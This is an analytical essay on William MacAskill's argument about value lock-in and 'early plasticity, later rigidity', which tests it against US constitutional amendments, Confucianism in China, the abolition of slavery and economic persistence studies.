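# Early plasticity, later rigidity: MacAskill's argument about value lock-in

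## What MacAskill claims

William MacAskill is a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a social movement and research field devoted to finding the most effective ways to help others. In August 2022, while an associate professor at Oxford, he published *What We Owe the Future*, a book for general readers in which he defends longtermism. In an interview that month with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he described longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present, though not necessarily the most important one.

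MacAskill sees two ways to improve the long-term future. People can make civilisation last longer, chiefly by preventing extinction, or make life better while civilisation lasts. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, he calls lasting improvements or declines in the average value of civilisation "trajectory changes", a term he borrowed from Nick Beckstead and narrowed. He guesses there that the future people should expect is worth less than 1 percent of the best they could feasibly achieve. If so, improving the trajectory has over a hundred times the potential upside of mere survival, although he adds that it is often less clear how to do it. In his argument about plasticity and rigidity, he argues that trajectory changes are possible and that the present is a good time to attempt them.

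### The argument's place in the book

MacAskill illustrates his argument by comparing history to molten glass (p. 6, quoted in Eric Schliesser's 2022 *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). Society is still hot enough for people to blow it into many shapes. At some point the glass might cool and set, and the result could be beautiful or deformed. It could also shatter before then.

In Chapter 2, MacAskill turns the image into a general pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity" (p. 43), with the US Constitution as his example. In Chapter 3, on moral change, he argues that the values a society ends up with are often contingent, and his main case is the abolition of slavery. In Chapter 4, on value lock-in, he combines the two ideas and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people.

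### What counts as value lock-in

MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event after which one value system, or a narrow set of them, very probably guides civilisation for an extremely long time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in*, by contrast, reserves the term for a state in which nobody can alter the values that determine the long-term future. *What is lock-in*, Formation Research's survey of definitions, prefers one by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill's argument needs to show only that change would be very unlikely, not that it would be impossible, which would be very hard to establish.

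The definition covers both good and bad lock-in. A tolerant constitution that lasted a million years would qualify, as would a sadistic one. Lock-in also doesn't require a single winner, so a world permanently divided between two ideologies would count. The definition doesn't specify how lock-in comes about. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson (2022) complains that the book mixes two quite different routes. In one, a single power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, competition among many powers leaves only the fittest values. The AGI argument relies mostly on the takeover route.

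### Significance, persistence and contingency

To compare one change with another, MacAskill uses a framework that he devised with Aron Vallinder and that Teruji Thomas developed further. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give the formal version. Significance is the average value per unit of time that a state of affairs adds. Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts. Contingency is the share of that duration that people owe to the event in question, because it would not have come about anyway. The value of the event is the product of the three:

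value = significance × persistence × contingency

Two of the book's examples illustrate the difference between contingency and persistence. *Jane Eyre* is about as contingent as anything can be, since nobody but Charlotte Brontë would have written that precise novel. The extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo that died out some 12,000 years ago, will persist until the end of the universe, but MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent. If the hunters who killed the last of them had held back, others would probably have killed them later.

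In an invented example, a government can pay a generous benefit for ten years, which nobody else would have paid, so its decision adds ten years of the benefit. Or the drafters of a new constitution can add a modest protection for minorities that will last 10,000 years. Their decision adds 5,000 years of protection if it would otherwise have arrived 5,000 years later, but only 50 years if rival drafters would have added it 50 years later.

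| Change | Value per year | Years it lasts | Contingency | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year benefit | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Protection, otherwise 5,000 years later | 2 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Protection, otherwise 50 years later | 2 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 100 |

The protection adds a fiftieth as much value each year as the benefit does, but in the middle row it is still worth ten times as much overall. In the bottom row, it lasts just as long as in the middle row but is worth only a tenth as much as the benefit. It would have come later anyway, and a persistent change adds very little value when it isn't contingent.

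Lock-in greatly increases the total in the bottom row. If the constitution becomes unalterable before the 50 years are up, the rival drafters never get their chance, contingency rises from 0.005 to 1, and the total rises from 100 to 20,000. Even a one-in-ten chance of lock-in brings the expected total to 2,090, about twice the value of the benefit. The possibility of lock-in is central to MacAskill's reasoning because it can turn a small head start into a permanent difference, and it can matter even if it is unlikely.

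### The argument in five steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Institutions and value systems tend to be easy to shape when they are new and to harden with age.
2. The values of the world as a whole are still plastic, because many moral views compete within one connected world.
3. AGI could end this plasticity, perhaps this century.
4. Which values then become fixed depends on contingent events, including what people do now.
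5. So influencing values now is unusually important.

Premise 1 covers institutions and values but not technology. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for plausible cases of technological lock-in and found almost none. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly worse than the rival Dvorak layout but too entrenched to replace. He doubts that Dvorak is better, and points out that anyone who expected to type for a million years would take the time to set up the best keyboard. Values differ because people who hold a bad value system mostly don't see it as a defect they want to fix, as a typist stuck with a poor layout would.

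MacAskill gave his reasons for premise 2 in *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. People can now communicate with anyone instantly, and they hold very diverse moral views, so any one of many outlooks could plausibly become the most popular. This combination seems historically unusual. According to the *End Notes*, the Roman and Han Chinese empires at their heights each held perhaps a quarter to a third of the world's population, yet were only dimly aware of each other. The distant future may be fragmented again because stars are so far apart. If the Milky Way were the size of the Earth, the solar system would be about ten centimetres across and the nearest other star some 400 metres away.

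For premise 3, MacAskill described to Patel a world with a single global culture, or a world government, that prefers ideological conformity. Today, leaders in such a world would still die and rivals might still appear. Digital rulers need not die, and a global hegemony has no competitors, so two of the usual causes of moral change would disappear. He did not think this very likely this century but considered it a serious possibility. Patel asked whether space settlement would prevent it, since nobody can easily control subjects who live light years away. MacAskill answered that it depends on whether settlement or global control comes first. Settlements around many stars, each with its own vision of the good, would be hard to conquer and could stay diverse for a very long time. He worried that one power would gain control before anyone left.

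Premise 4 makes this a reason to act. If every path led to the same final values, whether because good arguments always win or because one ideology always does, the timing of lock-in would hardly matter. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill used communism as an example. He said that, as things turned out, Marx will not be influential over the long term, but that a history in which communism won the twentieth century's contest of ideas is not wildly different from the actual one. If a communist world government had then acquired sufficiently advanced technology, it might have kept its ideology in place indefinitely.

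Besides the four premises, the conclusion requires that people can tell which changes in values would be improvements and that acting now is better than waiting. The forum post *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* sets out the case for waiting. Technology and understanding have both grown over time, so later generations may have more power over the future and a better idea of how to use it. But the chance may be gone by then, and there are few reliable ways to pass influence on to those generations. The post borrows the book's example of a charity for Scots in London, founded when Scots there were poor and suffered discrimination. Neither is true today, but the charity cannot change its purpose.

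MacAskill is more patient than the conclusion might imply. He writes in the *End Notes* that all the remaining unknowns make him more positive about building up resources to use in some decades' time than about acting immediately, for instance on AI policy that matters only if AGI arrives soon. The "now" in step 5 therefore covers a period of decades.

He does not want to fix present values either. He told Patel that nobody should try to lock in today's Western values, and that society should put off any such drastic step until there has been time for reason, empathy and debate. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a later instalment of his series, Schliesser grants MacAskill's good intentions but objects that he and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from the living, let alone from future people. This objection is about who may influence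 future values, and it would stand even if all five steps were sound.

### A pattern, a present condition and a forecast

The glass metaphor makes it easy to confuse three claims. The first is a generalisation about the past, that things harden with age. The second is that the world has not yet hardened, and the third is a forecast that AGI could harden it. Schliesser, who finds the argument's main claims contentious, also distinguishes the historical pattern from the plasticity of society today.

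Historical cases can support the generalisation if the sample is fair. Famous old institutions are a biased sample, because those that kept changing or fell apart are less likely to come to mind. A fair test would follow a set of institutions from their founding, including those that became more flexible again later.

The claim about the present needs evidence of how varied moral views now are, how fast they shift, and whether they are converging. The historical pattern is no substitute for this evidence and may even count against the claim. Christianity and Confucianism are around two thousand years old or more, so if value systems harden with age, we would expect considerable rigidity already. MacAskill can reply that such old traditions have only recently begun competing worldwide. That seems reasonable, but it means that premise 1 does little to support premise 2, which depends on facts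 about that competition.

No earlier AGI exists to learn from, so the forecast has to rest on reasoning about what such systems could do, who would control them and what would stop later generations from changing course. Past rigidity is weak evidence for the forecast, since three centuries of resisting reform is far short of a million years. The forecast could be right even if the historical pattern is false, because digital rulers without rivals would be a new cause of rigidity. Premise 4 is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so it needs evidence that history could easily have produced other values.

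### How special the present has to be

Critics have read the conclusion as more extreme than it is. Hanson takes MacAskill to be saying that no period in human history matters more than roughly the coming hundred years. MacAskill argued against a claim of that kind in his essay "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?". He reconciles the essay with the book in a note in the *End Notes*, where he says the essay's arguments count against this being the most influential time ever, but he thinks the case that it is an enormously influential time is very strong.

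Part of that case, in chapter 1, rests on economic growth rather than AI. For most of human existence the world economy barely grew, and even after farming began it took many hundreds of years to double. *What We Owe the Future* puts the most recent doubling at nineteen years. MacAskill argues that change at the modern pace can continue for only a few thousand more years, a short period in a history that might last millions. People who live during that period have more opportunity than most to affect how the largest changes turn out.

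Michael Plant (2023) remains unconvinced in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. Plant cites the hinge essay against the book and suspects that the appeal to AGI is special pleading, since people always think their own time is special. The distinction between "most influential" and "enormously influential" clears MacAskill of contradicting himself, but it does less to answer Plant's suspicion. Fundamentally, Plant wants good evidence that earlier people managed to shape the far future or, failing that, a convincing account of what is different now.

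## Historical cases of hardening

MacAskill's main example of early plasticity and later rigidity is the US Constitution. Delegates drafted it in 116 days in 1787. Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years, but only once in the fifty years before his book came out.

In a note to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill calls even that one amendment, the Twenty-Seventh, something of a fluke. James Madison proposed it in 1789 to restrain Congress from raising its own pay, but too few states ratified it. In 1982 Gregory Watson, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, noticed that it had no deadline and argued that it could still pass, in a paper that received a C. He began writing to senators, public anger at Congress helped his campaign, and by 1992 enough states had ratified the amendment.

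### The amendment record

The first six years and the last fifty leave out most of the Constitution's history, so the table covers all 27 amendments. The ratification dates come from *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (Albert, 2022).

| Period | Amendments | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1791–1804 | 12 | Bill of Rights (ten, all in 1791); lawsuits against states; election of the president |
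| 1805–1864 | 0 | |
| 1865–1870 | 3 | Abolition of slavery; equal protection; voting regardless of race |
| 1871–1912 | 0 | |
| 1913–1920 | 4 | Income tax; direct election of senators; Prohibition; votes for women |
| 1921–1960 | 3 | Start dates of terms; repeal of Prohibition; two-term limit for presidents |
| 1961–1971 | 4 | Presidential vote for Washington, DC; poll taxes; presidential succession; voting at 18 |
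| 1972–2026 | 1 | Congressional pay |

Amendments to the US Constitution have come in bursts with long gaps between them, even though the rule has always required the agreement of two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states. By 1912, the country had passed only three amendments since 1804, all in the aftermath of the Civil War. Four more followed within eight years. Albert reports that some people then worried the Constitution had become as easy to change as an ordinary statute, and members of Congress tried unsuccessfully to make amendment harder. Even if we ignore the 1992 amendment, the present gap of 55 years is shorter than the gap from 1804 to 1865.

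MacAskill's choice of dates sharpens the contrast. His fifty-year window just misses the amendment of 1971, and a sixty-two-year window would contain five amendments instead of one. Ten of the eleven early amendments were a single package, the Bill of Rights. People had demanded it before the Constitution took effect, so it seems fair to regard it as the last stage of the drafting. George Mason, a delegate from Virginia, had vowed that he would sooner chop off his hand than sign the Constitution without a bill of rights, according to *The Philosophy of Amendment*, an essay in the *California Law Review*.

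Albert thinks that amendment of the US Constitution has slowed. He divides its life into thirds and counts fifteen amendments, then seven, then five. But his thirds are unequal, since the first runs to 1870 and the second to 1951. Equal thirds from 1789 to 2022 contain thirteen, eight and six amendments. If the Bill of Rights counts as one change, the numbers are four, eight and six, so the last third had more changes than the first.

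The record suggests that the US Constitution's plasticity dropped sharply at the start and has since risen and fallen rather than declining steadily. In 1787 a few dozen men could choose the entire structure of the government. Nobody has had that freedom since, and their basic design is still in place. This supports MacAskill's practical point that founding moments matter, but it gives no reason to expect an institution to be harder to change after two hundred years than after one hundred.

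Some of the reasons that the Constitution is hard to amend today also grow with its age, while others don't. Reverence for the document probably grows with time. Madison hoped it would, while Thomas Jefferson feared it and wanted the Constitution rewritten every generation, or every nineteen or twenty years. The number of states has also grown, from thirteen to fifty, and it's harder to get three-quarters of fifty to agree. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon, whom Albert cites, calculates that the equivalent of the original threshold would now be about 62 percent, or 31 states instead of 38. But 48 states had already joined by 1912, just before a burst of amendments. Party conflict, another cause that Albert stresses, rises and falls over time.

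Counting amendments also misses changes made by other means. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine of "separate but equal" by reinterpreting an existing clause. No court can do the same for the rule that gives Wyoming as many senators as California, so some parts of the Constitution are much more rigid than others.

A few constitutional provisions were most rigid when they were new. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment that would interfere with the slave trade. The country's previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required all thirteen states to agree to any change. Members of Congress tried and failed to amend the Articles eight times, and this extreme rigidity led the country to replace them within a decade.

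### Korea, atomic weapons, the New Testament and climate change

The division of Korea is one of four smaller cases MacAskill gives in the same chapter. In August 1945 two American officers, working in haste from a National Geographic map, proposed the 38th parallel as the line between the Soviet and American occupation zones. The Korean War moved the front up and down the peninsula but ended with it near the same line. Income per person in the South rose from about $1,300 in 1953 to $37,900 in 2018. The 2018 estimate for the North, which MacAskill considers unreliable, is about $1,600. The case is striking evidence that a hurried decision can have large and lasting effects. But eighty years is short by the standards of his argument, and two hostile armies kept the line in place.

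The failure to control atomic weapons is harder to interpret. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. This was a lost moment of plasticity only if the two governments could have agreed, and they may have been too suspicious of each other for any plan to work.

The New Testament fits the pattern best. Early Christians read a wider range of texts, including additional gospels, and the contents were still unsettled in the fourth century. The Codex Sinaiticus, a Greek Bible from that time, includes two books, *Barnabas* and *The Shepherd*, that are absent from modern Bibles. Most churches have kept the same 27 books for about sixteen centuries.

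Opinion on climate change hardened long after the idea first appeared. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made quantitative predictions of warming in the 1890s, and the *New York Times* covered the subject in 1956, but American opinion split firmly along party lines only decades later. MacAskill concludes that advocates could have persuaded people more easily before the split. If so, opinion became rigid because it was tied to party loyalty, and the age of the idea mattered little.

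### Confucianism in China

MacAskill's longest case is directly about values. From about the sixth century BC, as the Zhou kings lost authority, Chinese thinkers developed the rival philosophies known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. There were far fewer than a hundred schools, and they borrowed freely from each other. Confucians taught self-cultivation, respect for parents and obedience to authority. Mohists taught equal concern for everyone and moderation in spending. Daoists wanted people to live in harmony with the natural way of things, and the thinkers later called Legalists wanted a strong state with strict laws.

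Schliesser points out that this was also the era of the Warring States. He finds a similar mix of intellectual fertility, constant war and political division in Machiavelli's Italy, and suspects that pluralism benefits from the absence of an empire, though he doesn't think it requires war. He notes that Max Weber traced pluralism to the division of labour, and Plato to the variety of human passions that democracy lets flourish. Schliesser argues that MacAskill describes periods when values were malleable without asking what kept them that way.

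In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals and tried to impose Legalist policies. Its officials burned books and executed scholars. The popular story that they buried the scholars alive is doubtful, and so is the claim that they wiped out Confucian influence. Both go back to Sima Qian, a historian who wrote under the next dynasty, the Han, and had reason to make the Qin look bad. The Qin dynasty collapsed after about fifteen years.

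No single school took over immediately. The early Han court mixed diluted Daoist beliefs and a search for immortality with Legalist policies, which it justified by Confucian ritual. Confucians could fare badly there. According to one ancient history, the scholar Master Yuan Gu insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager and was locked in a pigpen to fight a boar.

Historians have usually dated the Confucian victory to the emperor Wudi, who reigned from 141 to 87 BC. MacAskill instead follows the historian Liang Cai, who counted the Confucians in leading positions. She found only six in Wudi's half-century and twelve in the twenty-five years of Xuan, who came to the throne in 74 BC, which is four times as many per year of rule. Cai argues that the successful Confucians later invented a flourishing community under Wudi to give themselves a longer pedigree. The counts are small,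 but if she is right, Chinese official doctrine stayed open for about a century and a half after unification, even though unification may have made a single official philosophy possible.

Confucianism then lost influence. The Han dynasty fell in AD 220, China was divided for most of the next three and a half centuries, and Buddhism and Daoism spread. By the Song dynasty (960–1279) Confucianism was again the philosophy of government and public life, although its thinkers had absorbed much Buddhist metaphysics. It lost its official place for good when the empire ended in 1912, and Mao's government later attacked it as a relic of the old society. It has revived since Mao's death.

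MacAskill compares the Hundred Schools with the Song, more than eleven centuries later, when, he writes, the glass "had cooled and set". In between, Qin rulers tried and failed to fix one doctrine in place, and Han rulers established another, which weakened after their dynasty fell. This looks like several periods of rigidity with a looser period in between, and another loosening after 1912. Even under the Song, the rigidity had limits. Dong and Cheng (2024), in *Neo-Confucianism and the rise of science and technology in Medieval China*, describe a surge of scientific and technological development during this period. That is compatible with MacAskill's view, since he exempts technology from the pattern, but the image of glass setting fits the whole society less well.

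MacAskill has a good reply. Whenever an official philosophy lasted in China, it was Confucianism, and he cites modern survey answers as a sign that its influence survives. Mohism, the only other philosophy of the period with an organised school, never recovered. The number of serious contenders shrank and did not rise again through two thousand years of upheaval. The Chinese case is therefore better evidence that philosophies defeated early do not return than that the early winner stays in power.

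### How dominant cultures entrench themselves

MacAskill explains why values harden using the theory of cultural evolution, which applies models from evolutionary biology to the spread of ideas and customs. A culture that becomes dominant tends to entrench itself. Its armies conquer others and impose its values, and its rulers suppress dissent at home. Its share of the world can also grow as immigrants adopt its values and parents pass them on to more children.

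MacAskill's example of suppression is the Albigensian Crusade. The Cathars were a Christian movement in what is now southern France who rejected the authority of the Catholic Church and regarded the material world as evil. In 1209 an army answered Pope Innocent III's call to crush them, beginning a war that lasted twenty years. The French king Louis IX then continued the repression, and inquisitors hunted down the remaining Cathars. By the early fourteenth century the movement was practically extinct, ending its chance to shape European values.

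The Church had less success against Protestants, even though it had far more experience of suppressing heresy by the sixteenth century. Protestant princes had territory and armies, and the Reformation survived. The Qin dynasty and Mao also failed to eliminate Confucianism. Suppression works when the power behind it is overwhelming and lasts long enough, which is a much narrower claim than saying that dominant cultures entrench themselves.

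All of these mechanisms depend on power. A value system becomes rigid when its supporters win, whatever its age, and may become plastic again when they lose. Power explains the historical cases better than age does. The Civil War opened the Constitution to change again, as the fall of the Han dynasty and the end of the empire in 1912 did for Chinese public philosophy. This also fits Hanson's distinction between takeover and competition in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. The crusade was an attempted takeover of one region's religion, whereas differences in birth rates work through competition and require no planning.

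Schliesser observes that most of MacAskill's examples of lasting values result from conquest, and he argues that imperialists and religious monopolists are bad models for anyone who hopes to shape future values. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because MacAskill wants to keep values open for now. Schliesser's stronger objection is that MacAskill pays almost no attention to the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity. If values become rigid because one side wins, these institutions are central to the subject, since they stop any side from winning completely.

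Schliesser also objects to the role MacAskill gives technology. MacAskill says that writing let ideas influence society for thousands of years. Schliesser replies that writing also greatly increased the variety of ideas, and that technology has no built-in tendency to make values uniform. The New Testament illustrates both effects of writing. Early Christians wrote far more scripture than the Church kept, and it took church authorities to decide which books counted.

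### Choosing the cases

A more general objection is that MacAskill picked these cases because they hardened. The US Constitution could naturally be compared with the constitutions of the American states, which Albert notes are amended, on average, five times as often per year. New Zealand's parliament can amend its constitution by a simple majority, while Japan's constitution has not been amended since it took effect in 1947 and so never had an early flexible period. The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke helped to write in 1669, were supposed to remain "sacred and unalterable" forever but are now only of historical interest.

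Even a large sample of old institutions could make it look as though institutions harden with age when they don't. Suppose a hundred countries adopt constitutions, and none becomes harder to replace as it ages. Fifty are fragile, with a 5 percent chance of replacement each year, and fifty are sturdy, with a 0.5 percent chance. The average risk starts at 2.75 percent a year. After fifty years, about 43 of the original constitutions remain, 39 of them sturdy, and the average risk has fallen to 0.9 percent because most of the fragile ones have been replaced.

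The difference matters to anyone acting on MacAskill's argument. If institutions harden with age, acting early is valuable almost regardless of what one builds. But if sturdy institutions simply outlast the rest, an early reform to a fragile institution will disappear along with it.

A fair sample of historical cases would have to include constitutions, creeds and moral movements that failed. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a change, and include court rulings and quiet reinterpretation as well as formal amendments. They would also need to record attempts at change, because an institution that nobody tries to alter may be popular rather than rigid. MacAskill offers no such study. Schliesser similarly objects that MacAskill has no measure of plasticity to show that today's society is unusually malleable, and that elsewhere in the book he describes modern culture as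 homogeneous.

MacAskill has since put less weight on the past. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, he considers the objection that civilisation has always been in flux and almost nothing has had permanent effects. He accepts that there has been much flux but denies that it must continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably but still ends up in one slot. He argues that people have so far been unable to fix the future because they die, cannot fully control their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their deaths. New technology could remove all three limits, in which case centuries of change would not refute his forecast.

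## How contingent and how lasting values are

MacAskill's main evidence that values could have turned out differently is the abolition of slavery. Slave-owning was ordinary in the early civilisations of Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China, and Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. Slavery is now illegal everywhere. MacAskill thinks this depended on a campaign in one country that might never have got going, though many people assume it was bound to happen.

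### From Benjamin Lay to the Acts of 1807 and 1833

Benjamin Lay was a Quaker with dwarfism who kept a waterfront shop in Barbados early in the eighteenth century. Exhausted, hungry enslaved workers sometimes stole from him, and at first he whipped a few of them. Then, ashamed, he started asking them about their lives. He later settled near Philadelphia and began shaming Quakers who owned slaves, often with what Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, calls guerrilla theatre. In Burlington, New Jersey, he burst a bladder of fake blood, probably in front of John Woolman, who became a leading Quaker opponent of slavery.

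Other Quakers found Lay exasperating, but they made more room for dissenters than most churches did. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains that they had no fixed theology, felt uneasy about wealth and rejected violence. Slavery produced great wealth and depended on extensive violence. Quaker purists made slave-owning a test of who was really a Quaker. Slave-owning then fell steeply, at least among the Quakers who left records, and Anthony Benezet took the argument against slavery to a wider public.

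Many Britons disliked slavery, in the way that many people now dislike factory farming, but did nothing about it. In his 2006 book *Moral Capital*, Brown argues that the American Revolution created the conditions for a movement. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, the British blamed American planters, and each side could use the issue against the other. In 1787 activists in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. They organised petitions, and supporters boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution delayed them, but Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807.

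Slavery continued after ships stopped bringing new captives, though campaigners had expected it to die out. They proposed a register of enslaved people to catch smugglers, then milder treatment, then gradual emancipation and finally immediate emancipation. The historian Michael Taylor, whom MacAskill quotes in the notes to What We Owe The Future, argues that defending slavery remained popular until the early 1830s. Then the Tories collapsed, voters elected a more sympathetic House of Commons, and slave revolts convinced the public that slavery could not go on. Parliament passed the Abolition Act in 1833 and granted slave owners £20 million in compensation.

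### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. American independence had weakened the case for protecting Caribbean sugar, free trade was gaining supporters, and by 1806 the islands were producing too much sugar. If he was right, slavery would have ended without the activists, only later.

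Most specialists now reject this account. MacAskill's notes include estimates that British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that Britons paid 48 percent more for sugar in the first four years after emancipation than in the last four years of slavery. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Brown said he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable. He acknowledged that Barbados had become less profitable and that Britain had strategic reasons to end the trade in 1807.

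Something other than money could have made abolition likely, so refuting Williams on profits doesn't show that it was contingent. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Williams's claim about free-market ideology has held up better than his claim about declining profits. David Eltis, who rejects Williams's explanation, holds that liberal ideas made abolition likely. On this view, the more Europeans valued individual freedom for themselves, the harder they found it to justify denying it to Africans.

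Brown has moved some way towards that position, and says he is less sceptical than he used to be about the influence of new eighteenth-century ideas. Writers ridiculed the old legal excuse that enslaved people were war captives whose lives their captors had spared, and strong feeling became respectable. But liberal ideas did not have the same effect everywhere. Americans founded a republic on liberty but kept their slaves. France banned slavery in 1794 but never enforced the ban in several of its colonies. Brown thinks that France, Portugal and the Netherlands ended their slave trades only because Britain pressed them to. If so, the agreement of so many countries is weak evidence that abolition was inevitable, because they didn't reach it independently.

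Brown thinks the least likely development was that a movement began at all. Once each generation was fighting over slavery, he told Wiblin, some law against it became far more probable. He isn't entirely consistent about the rest. He told Wiblin that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but he told *Asterisk* that he wasn't calling worldwide abolition unlikely or highly contingent, only denying that it was inevitable. He has also taken back the word "accident", which he used in *Moral Capital*. According to MacAskill's notes, Brown said in conversation that abolition had many causes and wasn't a random event.

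To quantify the question, MacAskill imagines history rerun a hundred times. In his notes, he specifies that he is counting the reruns in which at least 1 percent of the world's people would still live in slavery when technology reached today's level. He thinks there is a better than even chance that this number is between ten and ninety. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because it allows for abolition largely succeeding in ninety of the hundred reruns. The 1 percent threshold is also low. In another note, MacAskill puts forced labour and forced marriage today at about 0.5 percent of the world population, so a world with twice that share could count as one where slavery survived.

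Brown himself guesses that slavery could have lasted into the twentieth century, but he doesn't extend that guess to the present. Delaying abolition by a hundred years would have been catastrophic for the people who lived through the delay. But in MacAskill's framework, it adds little contingency over a very long future unless something fixes values before the delay ends.

### Objections to MacAskill's history

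*What We Owe the Past*, in the journal Logos, accuses MacAskill of misusing the historians he cites. It says he makes a straw man of Williams to deny any link between capitalism and slavery. It also objects that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn said his own findings were consistent with a strong version of the "Williams thesis".

The charge about Blackburn mostly fails. On this point, Blackburn appears in MacAskill's notes only in fellow historian David Brion Davis's list of scholars who reject Williams's explanation of abolition. Williams also argued that profits from slavery helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution, and a historian can accept that while rejecting his account of why slavery ended. MacAskill gives the link between capitalism and slavery little space, but he doesn't deny it, and he reports Adam Hochschild's view that Williams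 deserves much credit for the point about profits.

Logos makes a stronger objection when it says that MacAskill leaves out Lay's politics. Lay's biographer Marcus Rediker, on whom MacAskill relies, presents him as an enemy of market values who wanted to remake every part of life. Most of that programme failed, but evangelicals, politicians and other Quakers took up the part that helped their own causes, which is how Brown thinks antislavery spread. Lay's story is therefore good evidence that a stubborn individual can start a moral change, but not that he can choose which of his values other people adopt.

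In Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Schliesser objects that MacAskill singles out Lay and never mentions Toussaint Louverture or Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the revolution in Haiti. MacAskill does credit that revolution and later revolts in his notes. Enslaved people resisted whether or not anyone in London sympathised, so the more their revolts contributed to abolition, the less it depended on a handful of campaigners.

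### An old institution that fell

The abolition of slavery supports MacAskill's claim that values are contingent, but it is evidence against his claim that they later become rigid. Slavery was thousands of years old, so if institutions become harder to change with age, it should have been among the hardest to change. Yet although hardly anyone in power questioned it in 1750, most governments had banned it two centuries later.

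MacAskill calls the period when the British abolition movement began a moment of plasticity. On Brown's account, a lost war and a divided empire created that moment, and how long slavery had existed had nothing to do with it. MacAskill could answer that abolition was so surprising because old institutions rarely fall. That answer is consistent, but it means that even very old values can become plastic again. The newer consensus against slavery isn't safe either, since Nazi Germany used roughly eleven million forced labourers.

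### Measuring persistence

One case can't tell us how long values usually last. Economists have tried to find out with persistence studies, which test whether events long ago still affect people today. Researchers check whether an event or custom that varied from place to place predicts modern differences. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, for example, found that Africans whose ancestors' ethnic groups lost more people to the slave trade are less trusting today.

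MacAskill discussed some of this research in a draft of his book. After critics questioned the studies' methods, he commissioned a review, and the results left him too unsure to keep the material. In that review, *Persistence: A critical review*, Jaime Sevilla (2021) re-examined seven papers. He asked whether each correlation was solid, whether the old event caused the modern outcome, and whether culture carried the effect.

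The papers use natural experiments to identify causes. For example, distance from the coast affected how many people slave traders took, but this works as a natural experiment only if distance affected trust in no other way. The papers also try to isolate culture by comparing the children of immigrants, who live in the same country but whose parents brought different attitudes with them. This comparison can't separate upbringing from genes.

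Sevilla found some evidence of lasting correlations in all seven papers, averaging about 0.28 standard deviations. The average causal effect was only about 0.11 standard deviations, so a difference of one standard deviation in what happened to people's ancestors moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile on the modern outcome.

Even this modest figure rests on little evidence. Only five of the papers offered a causal estimate, and three of those estimates were so imprecise that the average comes almost entirely from the other two. One is from the study of trust in Africa. The other is the effect of medieval self-government on whether an Italian city won a gold medal for resisting fascism in 1943–45. Sevilla ran that test himself after the paper's main outcomes held up poorly.

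He could not say whether such effects fade, stay constant or grow. Older events did not have visibly weaker effects, but the seven papers were too few and too different to establish a trend. He considers the question crucial for anyone who hopes to change culture for the long term.

### The dispute over neighbouring places

In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), the economist Morgan Kelly raised a more basic problem called spatial correlation, which means that places near each other tend to be alike. Researchers who treat a hundred neighbouring districts as a hundred separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Coincidental correlations are also easy to find on maps. If literacy and Protestantism both happen to rise from one side of a country to the other, they will correlate even if neither affected the other.

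Kelly checked 25 published studies. In 23 of them, adding simple controls for region or removing extreme areas cut the estimated effect to about half its original size or less. When Kelly also corrected for the similarity of nearby places, none of the 25 results passed the usual test of statistical significance. Kelly also generated fake modern outcomes with a realistic geographical pattern but no connection to history. In a typical study, the historical variable appeared to explain the fake outcome more than a third of the time, when it should have done so about one time in twenty.

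In *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020), Hans-Joachim Voth says he thinks Kelly greatly exaggerates the problem. Voth has a stake in the dispute, because Kelly criticised one of his studies, on medieval pogroms and later antisemitism in Germany. He objects that an earlier version of Kelly's work tested only the first and simplest calculation in each paper, while most authors go on to compare places within the same region. In a study of Protestantism and education in Prussia, random noise outperformed the real variable 56 percent of the time in the simplest calculation and 1 percent of the time in the fullest.

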